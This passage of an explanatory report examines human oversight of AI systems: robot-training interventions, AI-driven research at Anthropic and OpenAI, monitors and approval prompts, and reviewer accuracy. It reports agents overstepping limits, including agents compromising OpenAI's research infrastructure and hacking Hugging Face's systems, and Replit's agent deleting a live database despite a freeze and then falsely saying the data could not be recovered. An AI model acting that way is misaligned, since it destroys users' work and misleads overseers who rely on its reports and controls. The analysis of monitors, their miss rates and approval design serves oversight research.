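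If the robot was active throughout, the operator steered for about 38 minutes per task with the existing method and about 20 with PACT. She probably still had to watch for the full 63 minutes to be able to correct the robot, and the share of steps under human control doesn't count the time she spent watching without steering. Like a teacher's override rate, that share can also fall because the operator has stopped paying attention, though the success rate helps to detect this.

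*Res-HIL* (2026) showed similar progress with a robot trained to put a peg in a hole. On the easy version, the robot succeeded over 90 per cent of the time within the first few minutes of training, and it generally needed less human control than with HIL-SERL. On the hard version, the operator had to help for longer.

*UniIntervene* (2026) gives part of the operator's job to software that learns to intervene. It reports 57 per cent fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL and an 8.6 per cent higher average success rate on five tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a memory module. A successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), trains this software alongside the robot and keeps human override as an external safety layer, mainly for emergencies. Fewer human interventions therefore no longer mean that the robot needs less correction, because software may be doing the correcting.

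Human corrections can also be bad. *ROVE* (2026) treats operators' corrections of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and poor examples because the robots are so hard to steer remotely. It cites earlier work on robot hands in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the hand jump and left the robot performing worse afterwards. A jump like that could cause an accident, even if the operator took over to prevent one.

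These experiments used different robots and tasks, so their percentages don't show which method is best. They also mainly measure success, time and human effort, so a method could do well on all three and still regularly break expensive equipment.

### Changing a training run while it is under way

The overseers in these experiments block or correct single actions, but a trainer can also intervene in the training process itself. *Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) presents open-source software for this. Engineers usually choose the settings for a training run in advance. If something goes wrong, they stop the run, change the settings and start again. Meta's engineers had to restart the training of its OPT language model by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures.

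With *Interactive Training*, a person sees the model's progress on a dashboard and sends commands to a control server, which passes them to the training program. The program carries them out after its next update of the model. The person can pause or stop the run, change the training data, reset part of the model or return to a saved copy. They can also change the *learning rate*, which controls how far each update changes the model's internal numbers. The model keeps overshooting if the rate is too high and learns slowly if it is too low.

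The researchers describe three trials. In the first, an expert adjusted the learning rate while GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on Wikipedia text, lowering it when the model's error began to swing up and down. The model ended with a lower error on held-out text than a model trained on a fixed schedule. This is a single demonstration, and a better fixed schedule might have done as well.

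An AI agent replaced the expert in the second trial. The researchers deliberately set the learning rate to 0.005, 500 times the starting value of the fixed schedule in the first trial. At every step, OpenAI's o4-mini model received a summary of the training records and chose whether to double the rate, halve it or leave it unchanged. The model lowered the rate in time to save the run. This was an easy test, because the comparison run kept the bad setting throughout and nine halvings would have brought the rate back to about the normal value. The trial doesn't show that an agent could handle a fault whose cause is less obvious.

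The third trial used NeuralOS, a model that imitates a computer's screen by predicting the next image after each click. The researchers put it online and recorded 746 user sessions over 14 days. They added these sessions to the training data while the model was still training, and continually uploaded new versions for the public to use. The model became better at common tasks such as opening the Firefox browser.

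This software lets a person intervene at any time, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a command. A command can be requested, pending, running, completed, successful or failed, and none of these states means it is waiting for approval. When o4-mini changed the learning rate, the change took effect without anyone approving it.

Changing the learning rate is usually harmless, because a trainer can return to a saved copy of the model. The software records every command and lets her compare the new branch of training with the old one. Releasing a new version to the public is harder to undo, because people may already have acted on what a faulty model showed them. She could let an agent adjust the learning rate on its own but require her approval before any new version goes online. The software's design allows this approval step, but someone would have to add it. Zhang and colleagues also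 point out that whoever intervenes needs the expertise to know when to step in and what to correct, and that AI agents may have seen too few examples of such work to do it reliably.

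## Human decisions when AI helps to build AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now give agents much of the work of building a new model, beyond single decisions such as halving the learning rate in a training run. The agents write code, monitor experiments and look for the causes of faults. According to OpenAI, people still choose the goals and decide whether to train a larger model or release one. In September 2026, both companies published figures on how they divide this work.

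### What it means for Claude to "lead"

On 17 September Anthropic released a prototype of its "R&D Automation Index", which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Suppose a new model's maths scores fell last week. The upper levels would look like this:

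- **AL3, "collaborates".** A researcher tells the agent which records to compare and which change to test, and it does large portions of the work under her close direction.
- **AL4, "leads".** She asks the agent to find the cause and fix it. It does most of the work from that one request while she supervises.
- **AL5, fully autonomous.** The agent notices the drop, decides what to do about it, tests a fix and puts it into use by itself.

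By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of it. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

As with van Oijen's levels for simulators, a high level doesn't specify who makes the final decision. At AL4, a researcher may approve the fix before the agent applies it or only get a report afterwards, so the 26 per cent figure doesn't measure how many decisions took effect without anyone's approval.

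A more obvious weakness of the method is that Claude judged how much AI contributed. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then researched how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI contribution. If Claude tends to overrate the contribution of other Claude models, the 26 per cent figure is too high. It could also be too low if agents did work that left little trace in the records. Anthropic could check this by asking staff to rate a random sample of their own tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

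A constant bias would have affected the February figure as well, so the rise is better evidence than the level. But the boundary between AL3 and AL4 may make the rise look more sudden than it was, because a modest improvement in the agents could have moved many tasks across it within a few months. The index also measures work rather than consequences, so starting an expensive training run may count for no more than fixing a chart. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, but as of early December the August figure still seemed to be the latest.

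### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out clearly specified research while people direct it, even when the same work would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days. The definition sets no success rate, so it is unclear how reliable the system has to be. It also includes human direction, so a system that often needs help can still qualify.

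The agents often needed help. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This suggests that supervision affected results, but the person intervening might have saved the task or only told the agent where to find a file. The figure also excludes failed tasks, in which a person may have stepped in too late or missed the problem. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, so its figures share a weakness with Anthropic's index.

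By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers had agents running for a total of 3.1 workdays for each workday of their own, up from less than one before June. On average, each researcher therefore had the equivalent of about three agents working an eight-hour day to supervise, in addition to their own work.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's list of what model builders do: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The agents produced more of every type in August than in January, and their output of technical help and monitoring of training runs rose notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

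That fits OpenAI's statement that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. But the amount of text an agent writes is a poor measure of its influence. It needs thousands of lines to program an experiment but only one sentence to recommend abandoning it. If a researcher usually follows such recommendations, the agent plays a large part in setting her priorities.

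### From a code change to published weights

OpenAI's clearest statement about authority is that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". The table lists five decisions from easiest to hardest to undo. *Weights* are the internal numbers that make up a trained model. When a company offers a model through an *interface*, it keeps the weights on its own computers and users only send requests.

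| Decision | Who decides, according to the companies | What the company can take back | What it can't take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing code | Agents write much of it; Anthropic has people review code | The change itself, by restoring the earlier version | Data that the faulty code deleted or exposed |
| Running an experiment | People at OpenAI judge which ideas to pursue; agents do more and more of the rest | The results, by discarding them | Computing time, and anything an agent did outside the test environment |
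| Starting a large training run | People at OpenAI | The model's latest training, by returning to a saved copy | Weeks of computing and their cost |
| Deploying a model behind an interface | People at OpenAI | Access to the model | Whatever users have already done with its answers |
| Publishing the weights | OpenAI's statement covers this only if publication counts as deployment | The official download | Every copy that somebody else has made |

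A code change becomes harder to undo as later changes come to depend on it. Later changes arrive quickly at Anthropic, where engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter on average as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck there.

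An experiment belongs near the top of the table only while its agents can't reach anything outside it. The company can throw away the results, but that doesn't undo what the agents did to other systems. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a separate start-up.

A faulty training run mostly costs money if someone finds the fault before anybody uses the model. If the company has already let the new model write code or grade another model's answers, returning to a saved copy doesn't undo the effects of that work, and staff would have to trace what the new model had affected.

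After deployment, the company can still correct or withdraw a model, so the authority to do so matters as much as the original approval. When it filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic described who can pause a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether that authority would still hold if the company missed a revenue target. An executive who is formally allowed to stop a release but would lose his job for doing so is in much the same position as the assessor with orders never to depart from the software's score.

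Publishing the weights is the most clearly irreversible of the five decisions. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model, retrain it or pass it on, and the company can't switch those copies off. UNESCO's rule would put a human in charge of this decision even if software made all the others. Offering access only through an interface at first would give the company some time to find faults while it can still withdraw the model.

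People who make the large decisions also depend on the small ones. Suppose agents write a safety test, run it, and summarise the results for the executive who decides on deployment. She has the authority to refuse, but if the agents made a mistake in the test, the results may give her no reason to. Full human validation would require a person to check the test itself, at least for decisions near the bottom of the table.

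### Pausing and resuming training

OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 show people intervening at a higher level than single actions. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that ran the training environments, and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while staff strengthened the environments, tested them with attacks, and extended the monitoring. Some work then resumed under stronger controls, and some remained paused.

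On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra, OpenAI's new model, might have critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that the total allocation fell by only about 2 per cent, so the restriction mainly changed which models OpenAI trained.

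A pause can stop thousands of agents without anyone judging each action. It is also easy to reverse. If the alarm is false, the company loses two weeks. Resuming is riskier, because a model that still has the fault may do something nobody can undo. A company could therefore let software trigger a pause, as with the robot arm that stops by itself, and require people to approve the restart. OpenAI reports that it now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to restart a run.

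These pauses show that people at OpenAI could intervene and that doing so changed what happened next. They are weaker evidence that the company supervised the agents well, because it stopped them only after they had done the damage.

### Whether people can keep up

One view is that people can supervise far more work than they could do themselves. The Decoder summarises a scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while humans keep control of the direction. Anthropic believes it is on this path. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some experts at a July 2025 workshop saw AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Programmers have long relied on software whose output they don't read line by line.

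In that scenario, each person directs the equivalent of 100 to 1,000 workers. If each worker made ten decisions a day worth checking, the person would have 3 to 29 seconds for each one in an eight-hour day. The person could still choose the goals and decide on a release, but couldn't check all the decisions in between.

Anthropic has automated systems do most of the checking. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, much as the Blocker did in the Atari games. It examined over a billion decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system reads the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

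Approving a billion actions at ten seconds each would take 2.8 million hours, a month's work for more than 17,000 people. At half an hour per case, one person can review 50 cases a week in 25 hours. Automated monitors make human review feasible by selecting the cases, but these reviewers see only what the monitors select. Researchers provide further supervision by watching the agents they direct. But the number of harmful actions the monitors missed can't be determined from the researchers' observations or the number of blocked actions. Anthropic could find out by planting harmful actions and checking how many the monitors miss.

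The opposing view is that people supervise AI less closely as the work speeds up, and some of the best evidence for this comes from AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers, called for mandatory safety rules and asked companies to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI also says that several of its teams used to hold sessions to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This saves time, but fewer people may hear about what is going wrong.

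Anthropic warned in its share filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up the company's work, and that people may find those processes hard to understand and control. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

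Newer evidence suggests that the acceleration is large. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI could fully improve itself in less than a year, though this is a simple extrapolation from an uncertain estimate. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish emphasised METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

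Faster progress also leaves less time for the large decisions. If a company releases a new model every six months and people need six weeks to examine it, the examination takes up about a quarter of the interval. If the company releases one every three months, the examination takes up about half, unless the company hires more reviewers or shortens the examination.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI's contribution to AI development, which the company meets when it observes or expects as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part. On 10 November Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A forecast is a sensible basis, because a company that waits for test results learns about the speed-up only after the work is done. According to Zinner, the policy then calls for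 recording critical development work and using AI to search the records for threats from staff and AI systems. This should help people reconstruct what happened, but it doesn't require a person to review any particular decision.

Outsiders can't yet check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions by arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. They could examine the evidence behind a decision to train or release a model, but the plan Ghaffary describes doesn't give them the authority to block that decision.

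## AI agents that ask before they act

Inside Anthropic, automated monitors check what agents do and pass only a few cases to staff. Most other agent users have relied on a simpler safeguard, in which the agent asks before it acts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that carry out many steps alone. An agent's place in that range depends largely on which actions trigger an approval prompt.

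### From a proposed action to an answer

A language model by itself only produces text. It acts through *tools*, such as programs that read files, send emails or run commands. To use one, the model writes a *tool call*, which names the tool and gives the details. Separate software runs the call and can also hold it back.

Suppose a college tells an agent to close last year's apprentice records, and the agent decides to delete a folder of old portfolios:

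1. The model writes a tool call to delete the folder.
2. The software compares the call with its rules. Some calls always go ahead, and some never do.
3. If no rule settles the matter, a *classifier*, usually a second AI model, may judge whether the call is safe. In simpler systems, the call goes straight to a person.
4. If a person has to decide, the run pauses and the administrator sees the proposed action.
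5. She approves it, changes it or rejects it.
6. The agent receives her answer and continues, looks for another way or stops.

At the fourth step, she needs enough information to judge the deletion rather than just click. The prompt "Delete folder portfolios_2025?" gives her very little. A useful prompt would add that the folder holds 412 portfolios, that three of the apprentices have open appeals and that no backup exists.

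Products differ in the answers they let a person give. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) compare several in a report on managing the risks of agents. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, offers the three answers in the example. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has a simple confirmation and a second mode in which the person can change the details or add information. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks before taking actions with real-world consequences. It also requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines some high-risk tasks.

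Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the sorting in more detail. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, and in "auto mode" a classifier replaces most of the approval prompts. Tools that only read or search run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, because the programmer can review and reverse them later. Most other calls, including commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Its first stage is fast and errs towards blocking, and its second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flags.

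The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. But the full system let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent normally tries a safer route. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

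### When the agent should ask

In outline, the escalation rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) is that an agent should ask a person if its confidence *p* is below a limit *p*₀, if the action is irreversible, or if the action's cost *k* exceeds a limit *k*₀. Any one of these conditions is enough. Whoever runs the agent chooses the two limits.

The table applies the rule to three actions by the college's agent, with invented limits of 90 per cent for confidence and £50 for cost. In each case the agent is 95 per cent confident.

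| Action | Can the college undo it? | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file of final marks | Nothing to undo | Almost nothing | Go ahead |
| Email 300 apprentices their results | No | Almost nothing | Ask |
| Delete the database of old portfolios | Only from a working backup | Hours of staff time if the deletion is wrong | Ask |

Reading a file changes nothing, so the agent does it without asking. This is sensible when the agent needs a file of marks for its task, but less sensible with apprentices' medical records, which may pass to the company that runs the model. The three conditions don't cover sensitive information, so the college should restrict access to such files beforehand.

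The agent has to ask before sending the email, even though it is confident and the email costs almost nothing, because nobody can undo sending a wrong result to 300 people. The rule would also make it ask before sending a one-line thank-you note, which is just as irreversible. If the agent sends 60 such notes a day, the administrator will soon approve them without reading them. A practical version of the rule also has to account for how much harm a mistake could do.

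If the college has a tested backup of the database, the deletion is reversible, but restoring the data could still take a technician half a day, which would cost more than the £50 limit. If nobody knows whether the backup works, the agent should treat the deletion as irreversible.

Confidence is the weakest of the three conditions because it is the agent's own estimate. Some evidence suggests that agents ask more when a task is hard. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. The rule allows for this because high confidence never cancels the other two conditions. For example, an agent that is certain it has the right database still has to ask before deleting it.

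### What users do with the prompts

That study, published in February, also indicates how often a rule requiring human approval for irreversible actions would apply. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its interface for developers, and had Claude classify them. About 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would interrupt its user for approval about four times a day.

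The figure probably varies a lot between uses. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, and programmers can reverse most edits. Anthropic lists emailing a customer as an example of an action that can't be reversed, so an agent that answers customers all day would have a much higher share of irreversible actions. The classification also treated each call separately, so it would miss a series of reversible actions with an irreversible result.

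About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents with some safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent, though this is a looser standard than approving an action before it takes effect. When Anthropic's researchers checked by hand, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73 per cent. People were involved in 67 per cent of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest.

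As Claude Code users gain experience, they move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and interrupting when needed (on the loop). Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 per cent.

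The rise in interruptions may partly reflect active monitoring, as Anthropic believes, but experienced users may also have set harder tasks, which need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Although interrupting is a good way to redirect a long piece of work, it offers little protection against a deletion that takes two seconds.

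Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in the summer users approved 97 per cent of prompts for single actions, up from 93 per cent in an earlier count, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. By June, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt.

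Most of the approved actions were probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so having a tester check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share stopped to just under 90 per cent.

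The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and people may check more carefully when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since agents that ask less often get more work done. Still, these factors can't easily explain such a large gap. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most Anthropic subscriptions on 14 August, and in late October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

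### How Replit's agent deleted a database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025, he was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose software writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on code and actions, and SaaStr reports that he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) also reports that he had told it not to change any code without permission. But these were instructions in a chat, and the model could fail to follow them. According to SaaStr, Replit's software had no way to enforce a freeze. With an approval prompt, the software would have held the command until Lemkin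 answered.

The agent deleted the data after its database queries came back empty. When asked why, it wrote that it had panicked and destroyed months of work in seconds (Fortune, 2025). This message is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can write a plausible confession whatever happened. A more useful explanation is that the app used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. As a result, a command that would have been harmless in testing destroyed the real records.

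The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY. A rollback returns an app to an earlier saved state. Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, which may only mean that he had to start the rollback himself.

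The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that included database changes, and that Lemkin could have checked. It also thought "production database" was a grand term for a project he had quickly built to test the product. That is a fair comment on the scale of the accident, but many users of such products aren't programmers and depend on what the agent tells them.

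The deletion was therefore reversible, although Lemkin believed for a time that it wasn't. If he had accepted the agent's statement, he might have started over and lost data he could have restored. A rollback also discards whatever users have entered since the saved state, though none of these accounts mentions such a loss. If there had been paying customers, the hours without data could have done harm that a rollback couldn't repair.

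Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating test databases from live ones that same weekend. This limited the agent to the test database by default. Developers have to move changes to the live database by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. The company also gave the agent access to its internal documentation so that it would describe rollbacks correctly. Later it introduced Plan Mode, which lets users discuss the work without the agent changing any code, according to the announcement listed by PulseAugur.

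Separating the databases was the most important change, because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction and the user is asleep. Plan Mode helps only while it is switched on, and SaaStr doubted that it was a real freeze.

The separation also made recovery more complicated. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback doesn't change the database unless the user chooses to include it, and even then it restores only the test database. To recover live data, the user has to follow a separate procedure and choose a point in time to restore it to. Someone in Lemkin's position would now be less likely to lose live data, but would have to learn more to recover it.

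### Undo, delay and other substitutes for a prompt

If an action is easy to undo, the agent can often do it without asking. The college's agent could rename 400 files overnight, and the administrator could restore the old names in the morning. Databases can also let users go back to an earlier version. Neon, which supplies the database technology for this feature of Replit, describes how a user can preview an app as it was three days ago. The preview runs on a separate branch of the database as it stood then, which the software creates without copying all the data. The user can then check that the old records are there without touching the live ones.

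The college can undo an agent's changes only as far back as the software keeps its history, so a mistake that nobody notices for two months may be permanent. Undo also can't recall an email the agent has already sent. A backup has to be kept where the agent can't delete it, and somebody should practise restoring it before anyone relies on it.

The software can also delay the action. When the agent deletes the portfolio database, the software could hide it immediately but erase it only after 30 days. It could hold an email for ten minutes before sending it. During the delay, someone can still cancel an action that would otherwise be irreversible, and nobody has to answer a prompt if nothing is wrong.

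A delay puts the person on the loop, meaning the agent acts unless someone stops it, so it protects only if somebody who would object finds out in time. The administrator may never miss the old portfolios, but an apprentice with an open appeal would miss hers at once. The college should tell the apprentices about the planned deletion and make the delay longer than the appeal period. For urgent actions, such as warning candidates that an exam room has changed, even a ten-minute delay may be too long.

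In batch review, the agent prepares many actions and a person checks them together. The administrator could check all 300 results emails at four o'clock instead of answering 300 prompts during the day. She could also sort them to find what doesn't fit, such as an email addressed to somebody outside the college or twelve fails from the same assessor, which would be harder to notice one prompt at a time. The drawback is that she could approve the whole list with one click without reading the emails.

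A user can also approve a plan before the work starts. Users seem to take plans more seriously than single actions. According to Anthropic, they rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Many of the rejections were probably about quality rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. Replit's agent also presents a plan for review before it makes changes.

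Approval of a plan covers only what the plan contains. If the administrator agrees to "tidy up last year's records", she hasn't clearly agreed to delete them. Anthropic found that misjudging consent in this way was its classifier's main weakness. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but mistook a vague request to clean something up, or earlier approval of one similar action, for permission. A good plan therefore names each irreversible step and what it affects, and the software stops the agent if it attempts one that isn't listed.

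Finally, while an agent waits for approval, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose the agent has ten steps and the fourth, deleting the old database, needs approval. Steps five to seven use the space the deletion frees, while steps eight to ten only prepare next year's timetable. The software can hold steps four to seven and let the agent continue with the timetable. If the administrator answers after two hours and the timetable takes 90 minutes, the agent is idle for only half an hour.

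While a request is pending, the agent needs a correct list of which steps depend on which others. It could technically email apprentices to say that the college has deleted their old portfolios, but the email would be false if the administrator refused. The agent should also hold steps that assume she will approve. Once it has done much of the work on that assumption, refusing becomes harder for her, and she may approve the deletion just to avoid having to undo that work.

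### The Singapore Consensus and the limits of judging reversibility

The report by Bengio and colleagues accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its principle on human oversight is that people should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, because it "becomes impossible for humans to approve each action" as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. Under this principle, oversight can include approval, monitoring, batch review and checks by other AI systems, and an operator can require approval less often as an agent proves reliable.

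The report cites a Singapore government framework that lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. The third, which Roitman's rule doesn't include, would apply if an agent that normally changes five files a day tried to change 500. This trigger is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's confidence or on anyone having foreseen the particular action.

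Anthropic argues that a law requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that rules should instead require that people can monitor and intervene effectively. The usage data support the first claim. The second is less convincing for irreversible actions, because a person who intervenes even a second too late can't undo them.

Users can't review every action, but reviewing only the irreversible ones is much more feasible. If four of an agent's 500 daily actions are irreversible, a user can check those four. The Singapore position is therefore compatible with UNESCO's rule, as long as somebody can tell which actions are irreversible.

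An agent may misjudge whether an action is reversible in either direction. Replit's agent described recoverable data as lost. Mistaking an irreversible action for a reversible one is more dangerous, because the agent then sees no reason to ask. Anthropic lists this among the ways agents cause harm by honest error, as when an agent takes a shared resource for one that exists only for testing, or assumes that somebody else's work is its own. Such an agent might report with complete confidence that a deletion is reversible and affects nobody.

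The obvious remedy is for the people who run the system to decide in advance that certain actions, such as deleting a database, sending an external email or publishing a file, always need approval, whatever the agent concludes. They can also treat an action as irreversible until somebody shows otherwise, which is the opposite of how Canada's questionnaire treats unknown effects.

A fixed list can be wrong because reversibility depends on circumstances as well as on the type of action. Deleting a database becomes irreversible if the overnight backup fails, and changing a mark becomes irreversible once the college sends it to an employer. The software could check some of these facts before each action, such as whether a recent backup exists and when the results go out, but people would have to keep the list up to date to cover the rest.

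An agent may earn more freedom through a good record that includes few irreversible actions. Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 actions without a mistake, of which eight (0.8 per cent) were irreversible, and the college considers removing the prompts. Eight successes in a row are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a failure rate as high as 31 per cent. The record may justify letting the agent rename files unsupervised, but it provides very little evidence that the agent can be trusted to delete them. To be similarly confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, the college would need about 300 irreversible actions without a failure. At eight per thousand, that would take more than 37,000 actions in total.

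## What human review catches and what it costs

In Anthropic's test, people refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw. Reviewers of other kinds of decision have done better, but they also overturn correct decisions. A college that wants to know whether its assessors' reviews are worth the time has to count both kinds of mistake.

### How often people correct a machine

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets in which an AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer in some, while in others people tried to spot fake videos or predict whether an offender would be arrested again. Across the datasets, 1,229 people made more than 41,000 judgements, and the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

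People mostly kept their first answer. They switched only 34 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and they kept their answer 80 per cent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

The second figure overstates the detection rate because it leaves out every case in which the person had made the same mistake as the AI. In 100 average cases, the AI made 23 errors. People disagreed with 13 of them before seeing its advice and still disagreed with about 10 afterwards, so they caught roughly 45 per cent of the errors. They also rejected about 14 of the AI's 77 right answers, or 18 per cent. These are rough averages over very different tasks, and other estimates in the paper point to a lower detection rate.

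On these figures, the reviewers removed ten errors and added fourteen, so the AI alone would have done slightly better. That wasn't true of every dataset. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with a similar finding, that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But an institution often doesn't know in advance which of the two is better, so this finding doesn't show that it should drop the person.

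Mishra and colleagues also tested what makes people accept advice. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, so agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

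Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the two assessments agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change how often they followed it. Marking software could have the same effect on an assessor if it showed that its scores for content and for language both indicated a fail.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports much better results from teams that answered questions with AI help. They missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to adopt a correct answer, and when their first answer was right, the AI misled them only 1.7 per cent of the time. But when two AIs gave the same wrong answer, the rate at which teams were misled rose above 10 per cent. Detection therefore depends heavily on the task, the people and what they see on the screen, so a college can't assume that a rate from someone else's experiment will apply to its own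 reviewers.

### How a weak check can make things worse

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules requiring human reviewers can do harm, even if those reviewers catch 45 per cent of errors. He examined 41 policies and official documents on human oversight of government software, and concluded that most of the research contradicts their assumption that people can oversee the software reliably.

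The rule does harm because it lets an agency adopt software that it would otherwise have had to reject or repair, as long as a human has the final say. When the human misses one of the software's mistakes, the agency and the supplier can blame the human. The review thus creates a false sense of security and removes the pressure to fix the software.

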